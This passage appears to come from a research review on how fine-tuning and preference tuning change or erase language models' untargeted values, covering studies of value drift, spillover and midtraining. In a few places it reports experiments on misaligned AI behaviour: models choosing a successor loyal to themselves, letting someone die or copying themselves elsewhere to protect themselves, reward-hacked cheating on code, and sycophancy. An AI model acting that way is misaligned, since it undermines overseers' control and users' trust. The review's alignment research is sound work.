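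They simulated this with bell curves. With one curve for the old cluster and one for the new, the equivalent of SFT lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old behaviour while learning the new one, and the equivalent of reinforcement learning lost very little. But with a single curve for everything, reinforcement learning lost more than SFT, 0.70 compared with 0.64. Their explanation therefore depends on the model having a separate cluster for the new task before training starts. This is plausible for a large language model, but they assumed it in the simulation. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting in the simulation when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

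In their own experiments, KL divergence predicted forgetting less well, with a correlation of 0.52. That figure pools tasks with divergences from 0.4 to over 1,200, which could obscure a closer relationship within each task. But even within a task, larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. After training on general knowledge, the smallest Qwen model lost 14.0 points with a divergence of 3.0 when it imitated its own earlier answers, and 11.9 points with a divergence of 9.2 when it imitated the larger Llama's. Each divergence was estimated from only 100 examples, so this reversal may be noise. Smaller divergence does go with less forgetting when reinforcement learning is compared with SFT, but it is less clear that divergence explains the differences between SFT runs.

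### Learning rate, and what reinforcement learning forgets

Studies that compare SFT with reinforcement learning change several things at once, including the source of the training text and the kind of feedback. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) isolated the source of the text by using distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher model's probabilities for every token. They varied whether the student or the teacher generated the text and held everything else fixed.

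Forgetting depended heavily on the learning rate and little on who wrote the text. The student's average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. With one of the two training objectives, accuracy on the new task was also no worse at the lower rate than at the higher one.

This result weakens the claim that on-policy data are what protects old abilities, though it doesn't directly contradict the earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but their models then performed worse on the new task. A low learning rate may have been enough for distillation because the student receives a full set of probabilities at every token, which is far more information than a single example answer contains. On-policy data are probably most valuable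 when feedback is sparse and the alternative is to imitate unfamiliar text at a high learning rate.

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting that an average score hides. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) collected successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. It then measured how far accuracy on each question had fallen from its peak. For Llama 3B on coding, the average fall was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. For Qwen 3B on mathematics, the averages were 7.9 and 3.6.

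The texts were the same, so the difference must come from their order, which reflects how the model changed during reinforcement learning. If all of a model's attempts at a question succeed, or all fail, the algorithm has nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing from that question. Training on other questions can then damage a skill the model had mastered. If the model stops producing correct answers altogether, the algorithm has no successes to reward. Shen and colleagues reduced these losses by storing earlier successes and adding them back to training.

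When a model starts to lose a skill it had mastered, some of its attempts fail and earn less reward, so training again favors good answers over bad ones. The reward doesn't protect untargeted values in this way.

A KL penalty gives some protection against forgetting, but *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual penalty covers only prompts from the current task, so it can prevent forgetting only if those prompts are close enough to the old data. For example, a penalty on mathematics prompts may do little to preserve a model's advice about livestock.

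### From facts and skills to values

Applying these results to values is an inference, because Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. mostly measured accuracy on benchmarks. A fall in accuracy can be spurious. The model in Zheng et al.'s experiment would have seemed, on a benchmark, to have lost about 90% of its old answers, but it could recover nearly all of them. Some of SFT's large losses in the table above could also be spurious, and neither Shenfeld et al. nor Chen et al. retrained their models to check.

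Shenfeld and colleagues gave the starting and tuned models random Wikipedia paragraphs and compared which paragraphs had similar activations in each model, using a score on which 1 means full agreement. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, although the tuned models had learned the new task about equally well. SFT therefore reorganised representations unrelated to its task, though it may have reoriented them without erasing them.

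Theory also gives a reason to expect SFT to disturb judgments that its examples get right. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simple mathematical model of classification, that learning the style of correct examples can move the boundary between categories and so change earlier decisions. Reinforcement learning avoids this in the idealised case because it rewards every correct answer equally, whatever its style. The model produces only a single token, so the result doesn't prove that the same happens with moral advice, but SFT examples do usually have a consistent style.

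The closest evidence about values comes from safety and helpfulness scores. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics problems, which had nothing to do with safety, using a wide range of settings. Both scores fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. Larger models lost less, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off between new and old skills in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. But developers had deliberately trained safety and helpfulness into these models, so these values may be more or less fragile than a value that a model picked up in pretraining.

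Values may also be stored differently from facts. In the memory that Palit and colleagues study, each fact has one key and one answer. A value such as kindness can affect the answers to thousands of unrelated questions, so slow, random damage to individual associations might hardly affect it. A general shift towards a new style of answering could affect it everywhere at once, and reversing that shift might restore it. If so, a well-established value would be more likely to be suppressed than erased, but only experiments on values themselves can test this conjecture.

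## How preference tuning moves values outside its target

Facts and benchmark scores are only stand-ins for values. Two groups of researchers have measured values directly during tuning, and their results seem to conflict at first. One found that ordinary preference tuning hardly changes a model's opinions on contested topics, while the other found that training a model on a single value also shifts many others.

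### Opinions that came from the example answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. They treated a model's value on a topic as the stance its answers take. They adapted their 550 test questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries. The questions cover 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty.

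At each checkpoint, the model answers every question five times. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral, and the researchers average these probabilities over all answers on the topic. On immigration, a model might score 0.30 for support, 0.60 for neutrality and 0.10 for opposition. If support later reaches 0.45, it has drifted by 0.15. The labels seem reliable, since the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's label for 92% of the 100 answers they checked, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

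The experiments used four base models: Llama 3 with three and eight billion parameters, and Qwen3 with four and eight billion. Each went through SFT on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions with answers. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so neither targets opinions on immigration.

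SFT quickly changed those opinions anyway. In the smaller Llama, training on WildChat raised neutrality on immigration by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised neutrality by only 0.01 but support by 0.15. The models picked up the stances in their examples. Among the relevant examples, about 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

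A neutral score can mean that a model weighs both sides or that it declines to answer. Of the 500 neutral WildChat conversations that Bhatia and colleagues examined, 62% were closer to refusals and 38% discussed the topic evenly. The WildChat models may therefore have learned to withhold opinions more than to moderate them. If so, SFT may have suppressed a stance from pretraining without erasing it. Shrivastava and Holtzman found something similar when they recovered numerical associations from models that declined to state them.

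### Pairs that agree and pairs that disagree

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of responses. They compared DPO with PPO and SimPO. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm used in classic RLHF, and they ran it with a KL penalty. SimPO uses the pairs directly, as DPO does, but doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model. It trains the model to make the preferred response more probable per token than the rejected one by a fixed margin, and its updates shrink once the gap is large enough.

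The researchers concluded that preference tuning caused "minimal to no value drift". They suspected the data were responsible, because the preferred and rejected responses in most pairs took nearly the same stance. The ideal formula for preference tuning also predicts little drift when reward doesn't depend on stance.

To test this, they built pairs that disagreed. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two datasets and had another model write one response supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data the supportive response was always the preferred one, and in the other it was always the rejected one. These are the changes for the smaller Llama after SFT on WildChat, with UltraFeedback as the ordinary data:

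| Topic | Algorithm | Change in support, ordinary pairs | Change in support, pairs favouring support | Change in opposition, pairs favouring opposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | PPO | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Abortion | SimPO | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Immigration | DPO | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Immigration | SimPO | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
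| Climate action | PPO | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Climate action | DPO | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Climate action | SimPO | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

A larger gap in values between the paired responses changed DPO's results substantially but made almost no difference to PPO's, and SimPO responded clearly only on abortion. On climate action, PPO and SimPO raised support more with ordinary pairs than with pairs designed to raise it. The lack of contrast in ordinary data therefore explains DPO's small effect much better than PPO's or SimPO's. "Minimal" also understates a rise of 0.27, since the largest change that Bhatia and colleagues highlight from SFT is 0.38.

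They attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow more drift. The starting model mattered too. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO on pairs favouring opposition raised opposition by 0.42 on climate action and by 0.54 on economic and social policy. (The paper prints identical changes for Llama and Qwen here, so one set is probably a copying error.)

Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards but only partly instils others. The immigration results fit this conclusion, but on abortion and climate action the same Llama moved further towards opposition than towards support, even though it had rarely expressed opposition before. The conclusion fits the four-billion-parameter Qwen better, since DPO raised its support for climate action by 0.37 but its opposition by only 0.08.

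The constructed pairs targeted stance. The experiment shows that preference tuning can change a model's opinions when the data contrast them, but it does not show what happens to values the data were not meant to teach.

### Training on one value and measuring 66

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 of those other values, taken from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These values include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and discouraging excessive reliance on the assistant. Most concern how an assistant should behave rather than its views on abortion.

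The researchers used four base models, OLMo-3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 8 and 30 billion. They first trained each one by SFT on about 20,000 examples, after an AI judge had removed any that touched on the 66 values. The judge also compared responses in six public preference datasets. For each of 49 values, they selected 4,000 pairs in which one response clearly followed the value better, and used DPO to train a separate copy of the model to prefer that response. The other 17 values had too few suitable pairs. In a parallel experiment, they trained the base models by SFT on 5,000 synthetic examples of each value.

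They then tested every trained model on all 66 values. For each of the eight combinations of base model and training method, the results form a matrix with 49 rows for the values used in training and 66 columns for the values measured. For example, the cell in the "avoiding a preachy tone" row and the "honest creative feedback" column shows how much training on the first value changed the second.

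The test consists of 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, a gardener in Charlotte has read sources that disagree about whether to prune some roses before a frost, and wants a plain yes or no. The model can give the confident answer requested or admit the uncertainty. The judge scores how well the model's response follows each value, and the researchers average each value's scores over the scenarios that involve it, a mean of about 340 per value.

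If a is a model's agreement with a value before training and a′ its agreement afterwards, the score is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if agreement rises

G = (a′ − a) / a if agreement falls

The score divides a rise in agreement with an untrained value by the largest rise possible from the starting point, and a fall by the largest fall possible. A rise from 0.40 to 0.55 scores 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, and a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 scores −0.10/0.40, or −0.25. A score of −1 means the trained model never follows the value. If falls were also divided by the largest possible rise, a drop from 0.90 to 0.30 would score −6, and a few such cases would dominate the matrix.

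### How far the effects spread

Training succeeded on its target values, with average scores between 0.26 and 0.42 across the eight matrices, but it also moved other values. In the DPO matrix for the smaller Qwen, the trained value's average score was 0.33, while untrained values changed by an average of 0.18, ignoring sign. In terms of raw agreement, those averages are 17 points for the target and 10 points for each of the others. The lowest score was −0.79, meaning that training on one value removed almost four-fifths of the model's agreement with another.

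Training on values with related purposes tended to have similar effects on other values. Liu and colleagues used the activations of an OLMo-3 model to sort a larger set of 266 values into four groups: "attunement" (healthy relationships and users' emotional growth), "rigor" (careful reasoning and good work), "stewardship" (society and third parties), and "integrity" (professional norms and intellectual honesty). Among the 49 trained values, those in the same group had effects on the other values that were 2.6 standard deviations more similar than expected by chance. For a grouping based on written descriptions, the figure was only 0.95.

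Training a model toward a good value can also have unwelcome effects on its other values. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate. In better-known cases, models are trained on narrow harmful data, which can make them misbehave much more broadly.

Some of the spread probably comes directly from the training pairs. The researchers assigned each pair to one value, but the two responses could still differ on others. Suppose that 2,000 of the 4,000 pairs chosen for avoiding a preachy tone also differ in how many warnings they give, and that the less preachy response gives fewer warnings in 1,800 of them. DPO would then have 1,800 examples favouring fewer warnings and 200 favouring more, so the data would reward leaving out warnings because tone and warnings are correlated in the selected pairs.

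The test also pits values against each other. When a trained model switches from one action to the other, the value behind the new action usually gains and the opposing value loses. A value's score can therefore fall because training strengthened the values opposing it, even if the model would still follow that value when nothing opposed it. The matrix measures how a model prioritizes values, which is only part of whether it has kept them.

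A value can also shift in individual scenarios without changing on average. If a model becomes more cautious in half the scenarios and less cautious by the same amount in the other half, its average caution stays the same, but these shifts may closely follow its shifts in another value. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured whether values shift together in this way from one scenario to the next. They used examples in the prompt to steer four models towards or away from particular values, and found that interventions with similar gains on the target value could differ in how strongly they made other values shift together.

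### Predicting the spillover before training

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict which values would move together. For each value, they had the base model write responses that followed it and responses that violated it. One of their methods computes a persona vector, which is the difference between the average activations for the two sets.

The researchers ranked pairs of values by the cosine similarity of their vectors and compared the ranking with the measured spillover. The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45. Ranking the pairs by the similarity of their written descriptions, as measured by a standard text-similarity model, gave only 0.05. Values with very different descriptions can still lead to the same behavior, as is often the case with avoiding a preachy tone and respecting a user's risky choices.

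A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so it is too weak to forecast what training will do to a particular pair of values. Similarity is the same in both directions but spillover can differ, which partly limits how well similarity can predict it. Still, Liu and colleagues calculated that a symmetric predictor could reach 0.89. Random variation between training runs lowers the practical limit further. In a pilot with nine values (Liu, 2026, *May research note*), repeating the experiment with different divisions of the data gave correlations of about 0.8, and training a different model gave about 0.63. Persona vectors reached a correlation of 0.32.

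Even so, the result connects the effects of tuning to what a model represented beforehand. The vectors were computed from base models without any of the training pairs, yet they predicted some of the later changes in behaviour. This doesn't prove that the vectors cause the spillover. Responses that follow two related values may have similar wording, which would affect both the activations and what the model learns from the pairs.

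Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen on 64 sets of six values, then placed an answer that violated one of those values in the conversation history. Models were more likely to return to their trained behaviour when the persona vectors for their trained values were more similar, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions was not significantly related to whether models returned to that behaviour.

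### What the agreement between models means

Liu and colleagues compared the similarities between all 66 persona vectors across models and training methods and found an average correlation of 0.84. Two values with similar vectors in OLMo therefore tend to have similar vectors in Qwen.

This figure measures only relative positions. The models have different activation spaces, so the agreement does not mean that a direction from OLMo would work in Qwen. It also does not mean that the models give honesty equal weight, since a model that always lies could still represent honesty and candour close together. The models responded to the same instructions for following or violating each value, which probably made their maps more alike. Similar maps can also produce different categories. When Liu and colleagues grouped the 266 values separately with OLMo and Qwen, the overlap between the two groupings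 scored 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

The spillover matrices agreed somewhat less, with an average correlation of 0.76. Correlations between models trained by the same method ranged from 0.87 to 0.94, but those models had learned from the same examples. Correlations between DPO and SFT models, which had learned from different examples, ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. These lower correlations are better evidence that the pattern of spillover depends on the values and not just on one dataset.

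### Why ordinary data can leave opinions alone

The amount of training can't explain why Liu and colleagues saw much more movement than Bhatia and colleagues did with ordinary data. Bhatia and colleagues' DPO training processed about 45 times as many pairs over its three passes through the data as each of Liu and colleagues' runs did, and its learning rate was twice as high.

The content of the pairs explains this better. According to Liu and colleagues' judge, the two responses differ clearly on at least one of the 66 values in 93% of UltraFeedback pairs. The dataset therefore has many signals about how an assistant should behave, but few about whether to support abortion. The signals about conduct also partly cancel, because the preferred response might be more candid than the other in one pair and less candid in the next. Liu and colleagues instead chose 4,000 pairs for each value and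 made the preferred response follow it every time. Weak or mixed signals can leave a value roughly where it was, while concentrated training on one value also moves neighbouring values.

The starting models may also explain some of the difference. Bhatia and colleagues' models had already learned strong tendencies from WildChat or Alpaca, whereas Liu and colleagues excluded value-related examples from the SFT that preceded DPO. A model with weakly established priorities may be easier to change. The two studies also measured different things, and neither tested whether training on conduct changes political opinions. It plausibly could, because one of the 66 values is reticence about political opinions, and a more reticent model would score as more neutral in Bhatia and colleagues' test.

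Real preference data is not always balanced, either. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied the ordinary post-training of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 assistant. Safety-related values became more prominent in its answers during SFT and less prominent during DPO. The researchers predicted the DPO changes from the dataset alone by measuring how far the activation differences within each preference pair pointed along each value's vector. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.741, although they warn of possible confounders in their longer account, *Where do LLM values come from?* (2026). Whether preference tuning changes a value therefore depends on the particular pairs, and developers can partly check this in advance.

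### Changed answers with the representation intact

All these studies measured what models write, so a fall in a value's score doesn't show that the model lost its representation of that value. Besides training models on each of the nine values, Liu's pilot used a system prompt to tell a copy without this training to follow one value, then measured the effect on the others. The pattern of spillover correlated significantly with the pattern from DPO. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so a model can downgrade one value in favour of another while keeping everything it learned about both.

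This may have happened during OLMo-3's training. Sun and colleagues found that the model's safety-related values changed during DPO, but its moral directions apparently hardly moved during the same stage in Reblitz-Richardson's measurements. The two studies examined different concepts, so the comparison is only suggestive. Neither Bhatia and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues refitted probes or timed relearning for the values whose scores fell, so we can't tell from their results whether those values were suppressed or erased.

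## Values followed through later training that ignored them

To find out how long an untargeted value lasts, it helps to know how strong it was at the start, but this is hard to measure for a value from pretraining. Several groups have therefore added a value themselves, trained the model on something unrelated, and tested it again. They usually add the value by midtraining, which is further training on documents between pretraining and instruction tuning. Some groups found that the value lasted, and others found that it faded.

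### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals as the value to add because standard alignment data rarely addresses animal welfare. This makes it fairly easy to tell which training caused a change in how a model treats animals.

Their test, called ANIMA, has 26 questions. One asks for good ways to relocate a colony of foxes from a city park. Another comes from a farmer who has to schedule a long-lasting spray across 1,200 acres of corn. The farmer doesn't mention wildlife, so the model gets credit for raising the subject. A second language model reads each answer and marks it pass or fail on whichever of 13 dimensions apply. The score is the average of these marks, and refusals score badly. The dimensions include acknowledging evidence that an animal can feel pain, suggesting realistic ways to reduce harm, and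 not extending moral concern to things that almost certainly can't feel. Brazilek and Tidmarsh have not yet compared the judge's marks with human experts' marks.

They taught the value to two copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B assistant. One copy trained on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news articles. The documents present animal welfare as something competent institutions take into account, but never tell the reader to care about animals. Many also state that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest develop empathy for non-human beings. The other copy trained on a similar number of question-answer pairs in which an assistant answers compassionately, for example about the treatment of yaks on organic farms. Both copies then trained on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

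| Unrelated examples since | Taught with documents | Taught with question-answer pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large effect at first, but training on 2,500 unrelated examples removed most of it. After 5,000 examples, the difference between the two copies was no longer significant.

The scores don't clearly show that the value disappeared, because both rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, although the training data in that period ignored animals. ANIMA partly measures how well a model answers questions of any kind. An untuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.2%, and training on 5,000 ordinary instructions raised that to 17.2% or 20.4%, depending on the dataset. A score of 52% therefore reflects both compassion and general skill at answering.

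A better comparison is with a model that wasn't trained on documents about animal welfare. In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained the same assistant on documents about urban density, then on 5,000 unrelated examples. It scored 44.8%, while a model trained on animal-welfare documents and then on the same unrelated examples scored 55.7%. So the animal-welfare documents had lost their advantage over question-answer pairs, but they still had an effect of about 11 points. Without the urban-density model's score before the unrelated training, we can't say what share of the original effect remained.

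The comparison between documents and question-answer pairs has a serious confound. The documents were much longer, and training counted every token in them but only the answers in the pairs. The copy trained on documents therefore learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, and the copy trained on pairs from 0.19 million. The initial gap may reflect this 27-fold difference more than the format. The experiments also used only one small model and a few thousand examples.

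### Which later training does the damage

In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from the base version of Llama and trained it on 5,400 documents. Ordinary SFT then greatly reduced its compassion score, but reinforcement learning from AI feedback did not. The reward model in that training scored answers for general quality. We would expect this difference if models tend to forget less during reinforcement learning than during imitation.

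A follow-up from the same group is less reassuring about reinforcement learning. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 3,000 animal-compassion documents and varied the subject of its later training. They used 5,000 examples from either Dolly, a collection of general questions and writing tasks, or Magicoder, a collection of programming problems. On the 30 English questions of an expanded ANIMA, the model scored 60.2% before this training, 35.7% after Dolly and 65.2% after Magicoder. The rise after Magicoder was not statistically significant.

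They also ran reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts. On the full set of 114 questions in several languages, the model scored 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding training. Before training, it had scored 38.6% on the non-English questions and higher on the English ones, so both runs must have lowered its score. The helpfulness run used the same type of OpenAssistant reward model as the earlier experiment, where reinforcement learning had done no harm, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't protect this value reliably. The coding run used a different reward model, so we can't attribute the gap between the two scores to subject alone.

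Seawell and colleagues think that helpfulness data interferes more because it uses the same internal representations as compassion, while code uses different ones. That is plausible, but their scores measure only behaviour. Style could also explain the difference, because Dolly's answers are often short, and a short answer to the farmer has less room for the considerations that ANIMA rewards. If so, the damage should extend beyond animals, and to some extent it did. On English questions about general moral reasoning, the model scored 46.4% after Dolly and 71.9% after Magicoder, with the widest gap on explaining trade-offs (24.0% against 69.6%).

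Under either explanation, the later data could lower compassion without containing any argument against it, just by including example answers about pests, recipes and farms that leave animals out.

### A taste for cheddar and a preference for America

Compassion is broad and difficult to score. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied two preferences that are much easier to measure. They wrote a constitution of five rules for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. One rule lists six cheeses the model likes, including mild cheddar and Monterey Jack, and six it dislikes, including Stilton and Brie de Meaux. Another requires it to favour America. The original model had neither preference.

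The model was trained on the constitution in three stages. It first trained on synthetic documents about the rules, then imitated answers that followed them, and finally went through reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following them. In the test, the model chooses between a liked and a disliked cheese, in all 36 combinations, or between an American and a foreign company, such as IBM and Fujitsu, in 60 pairs. Each pair appears in both orders and in five phrasings, and declining to choose counts against the preference. After all three stages, the model almost always picked the liked cheese and the American company.

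The study mostly examines later training that rewards breaking the other rules, but it also includes controls in which the reward didn't oppose any of them. After one set of controls, the model still chose the listed cheese 90.0% to 99.7% of the time, while it chose American companies 18.8% to 89.0% of the time. In another control, two versions of the model were trained for 50 steps to fix software bugs, and afterwards they chose the American company 59.5% and 77.0% of the time.

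The low end of the first range exaggerates the loss, because some of those runs began before the constitution's reinforcement learning stage, when the preference for America was at a different level. The bug-fixing runs began after that stage, so their lower figures show a clear decline, though each figure comes from a single run.

Nobody has tested why the two preferences fared so differently, and the two explanations here are guesses. The cheese test uses exactly the twelve names in the constitution, so a model could pass it by remembering a short list, whereas favouring American companies means applying a general principle to many names. Ordinary requests may also call for neutral advice about companies more often than about cheese.

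The evidence here is against the idea that a preference lasts longer if it rests on a deeper value. Khursheed and colleagues wrote one version of the constitution in which loyalty to America was the core value and the reason for everything else, including the choice of cheese. In the first set of controls, the model with this constitution kept its preference in cheese better than its loyalty to America.

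Rewarding the constitution during the later training didn't reliably help either. The controls that rewarded it ended with a preference for America of between 18.8% and 52.3%. Perhaps their prompts seldom gave the model a chance to take America's side, so the rule had little effect on the reward.

The preference for cheese did not always last either. After reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the model from one run chose the listed cheese on 359 of 360 questions, while the model from another run with the same starting model chose it on only 46.4%. Because runs can vary this much, a single run is poor evidence of whether a value lasts.

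### Models that read different stories about AI

The clearest evidence that values persist comes from models whose training data differed from the start of pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with only the text about AI varied. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more got the ordinary text plus synthetic stories, articles and papers, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a difficult choice. The AI systems behave well in one model's synthetic text and badly in the other's.

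The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the questions that had inspired the synthetic documents. The figure was 31% with AI discussion filtered out, 51% with the added stories of bad behaviour, and 9% with the added stories of good behaviour. The stories of good behaviour were just as effective on questions that had not inspired any documents, lowering the rate from 40% to 6%.

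All four models then went through identical post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of SFT followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs. The safety data in this training was mostly about misuse, such as dangerous requests and toxic language. It covered little of the deception and power-seeking described in the synthetic documents. Afterwards, when prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

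A difference in pretraining survived substantial later training, but only in one direction. Post-training doesn't always preserve the order the models started in, since the model that had read extra stories about misbehaving AI started out worse than the ordinary model and ended up better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Adding those stories in other ways did leave a lasting increase in misalignment.

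### Where the effect washed out

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

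On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies still differed in the expected order, though by less than in the original study. On more realistic conversation tests, the two kinds of document usually led to similar scores, and both copies did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On agentic tests, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document about alignment may make the subject more salient to the model and so help it learn good behaviour from reinforcement learning.

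These results conflict less with Tice and colleagues' than they appear to. Where the two studies used the same questions, both found that the effect lasted. OpenAI also found that the effect never carried over to less similar situations, so later training can't have removed it there.

Another experiment did show a trained disposition fading under harmless training. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (July 2026), de la Fuente and Conmy started with two versions of Qwen3-32B that another team had trained to see the world in terms of impermanence. This philosophy was meant to make the model less inclined to protect itself, and the test measured how often it let someone die or copied itself elsewhere in simulated scenarios. One version was trained only on example answers, and the other was trained on documents about the philosophy before the example answers.

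Both versions were then trained on generic questions with answers written by Qwen itself. Their reasoning ability recovered from the damage of the earlier training, but their old misbehaviour also came back. At its worst point, the version trained only on examples had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour, and the version also trained on documents had lost 39%. These results come from one run per version, and the second version had more total training on the philosophy.

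Timing made a large difference. The model kept both its reasoning ability and the new disposition when de la Fuente and Conmy mixed Qwen's generic answers into the original training on examples, but the disposition eroded when they added the same kind of data afterwards. Evidently, training on unrelated material does no harm as long as examples of the value continue alongside it.

### Two per cent of the examples

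The sharpest reversal comes from later data that contradicted the value. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can either follow a charter that shares out the work fairly or hire the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. After general instruction tuning, the model learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so either motive gave the right answer.

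When the two motives would later lead to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew against the charter. This cut the rate to 13%. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% when 2% of its training examples favoured the charter.

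One possible reason that 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining is that the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives. "Hire the cheapest crew" therefore fitted every example in the contaminated data, while "follow the charter" fitted only 98%. Training that favored a single rule for all the data would favor the first. The experiment doesn't test this interpretation directly, but it would explain why varying the amount of midtraining, up to a billion tokens, mattered less than varying the examples.

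In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used fine-tuning examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM then followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had never read the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The omitted clauses therefore kept some of their effect, but much less reliably than the demonstrated ones.

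In a second invented setting, the models were first trained on documents about "Python 4", a programming language with unusual rules, and then on examples that used only half of those rules. Their use of the other half declined during this later training. The examples didn't contradict the missing rules, but training on so much code without them may have had a similar effect to contradicting them.

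### Order, amount or conflict

Brazilek and Tidmarsh noticed that their results conflicted with those of Tice and colleagues, and suggested that training order was the reason. They added documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues added them before any assistant training. Training order can't be the whole explanation, because one of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments started from a base model and SFT still greatly reduced its compassion.

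Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so a value needn't be present from the start. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) took models that had received values at different stages and trained them all on 60,000 texts about chemistry. Every model's value scores fell, but the models that had received the values from the first token of pretraining still scored highest. They had also scored highest before the chemistry training, so this doesn't show that they lost less. Replaying 3,000 safety examples alongside the chemistry texts prevented most of the loss in every model.

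The amount of data doesn't sort the results neatly either:

| Study | Text about the value | Later training | Effect afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens | About 4 billion tokens of SFT, then DPO | Lasted |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens | Reasoning SFT and reinforcement learning | Lasted on similar questions only |
| Baines and colleagues | 190 million tokens | 8,192 examples that fit the value | Lasted |
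| Baines and colleagues | 190 million tokens | The same, with 2% opposed | Mostly lost |
| Seawell and colleagues | 3,000 documents | 5,000 coding examples | Lasted |
| Seawell and colleagues | 3,000 documents | 5,000 helpfulness examples | Partly lost |

More text probably helps, and OpenAI gives its use of less text as one possible reason for its negative results. But 190 million tokens were not enough when a few examples contradicted the text, even though a few thousand documents were enough when the later training was about code.

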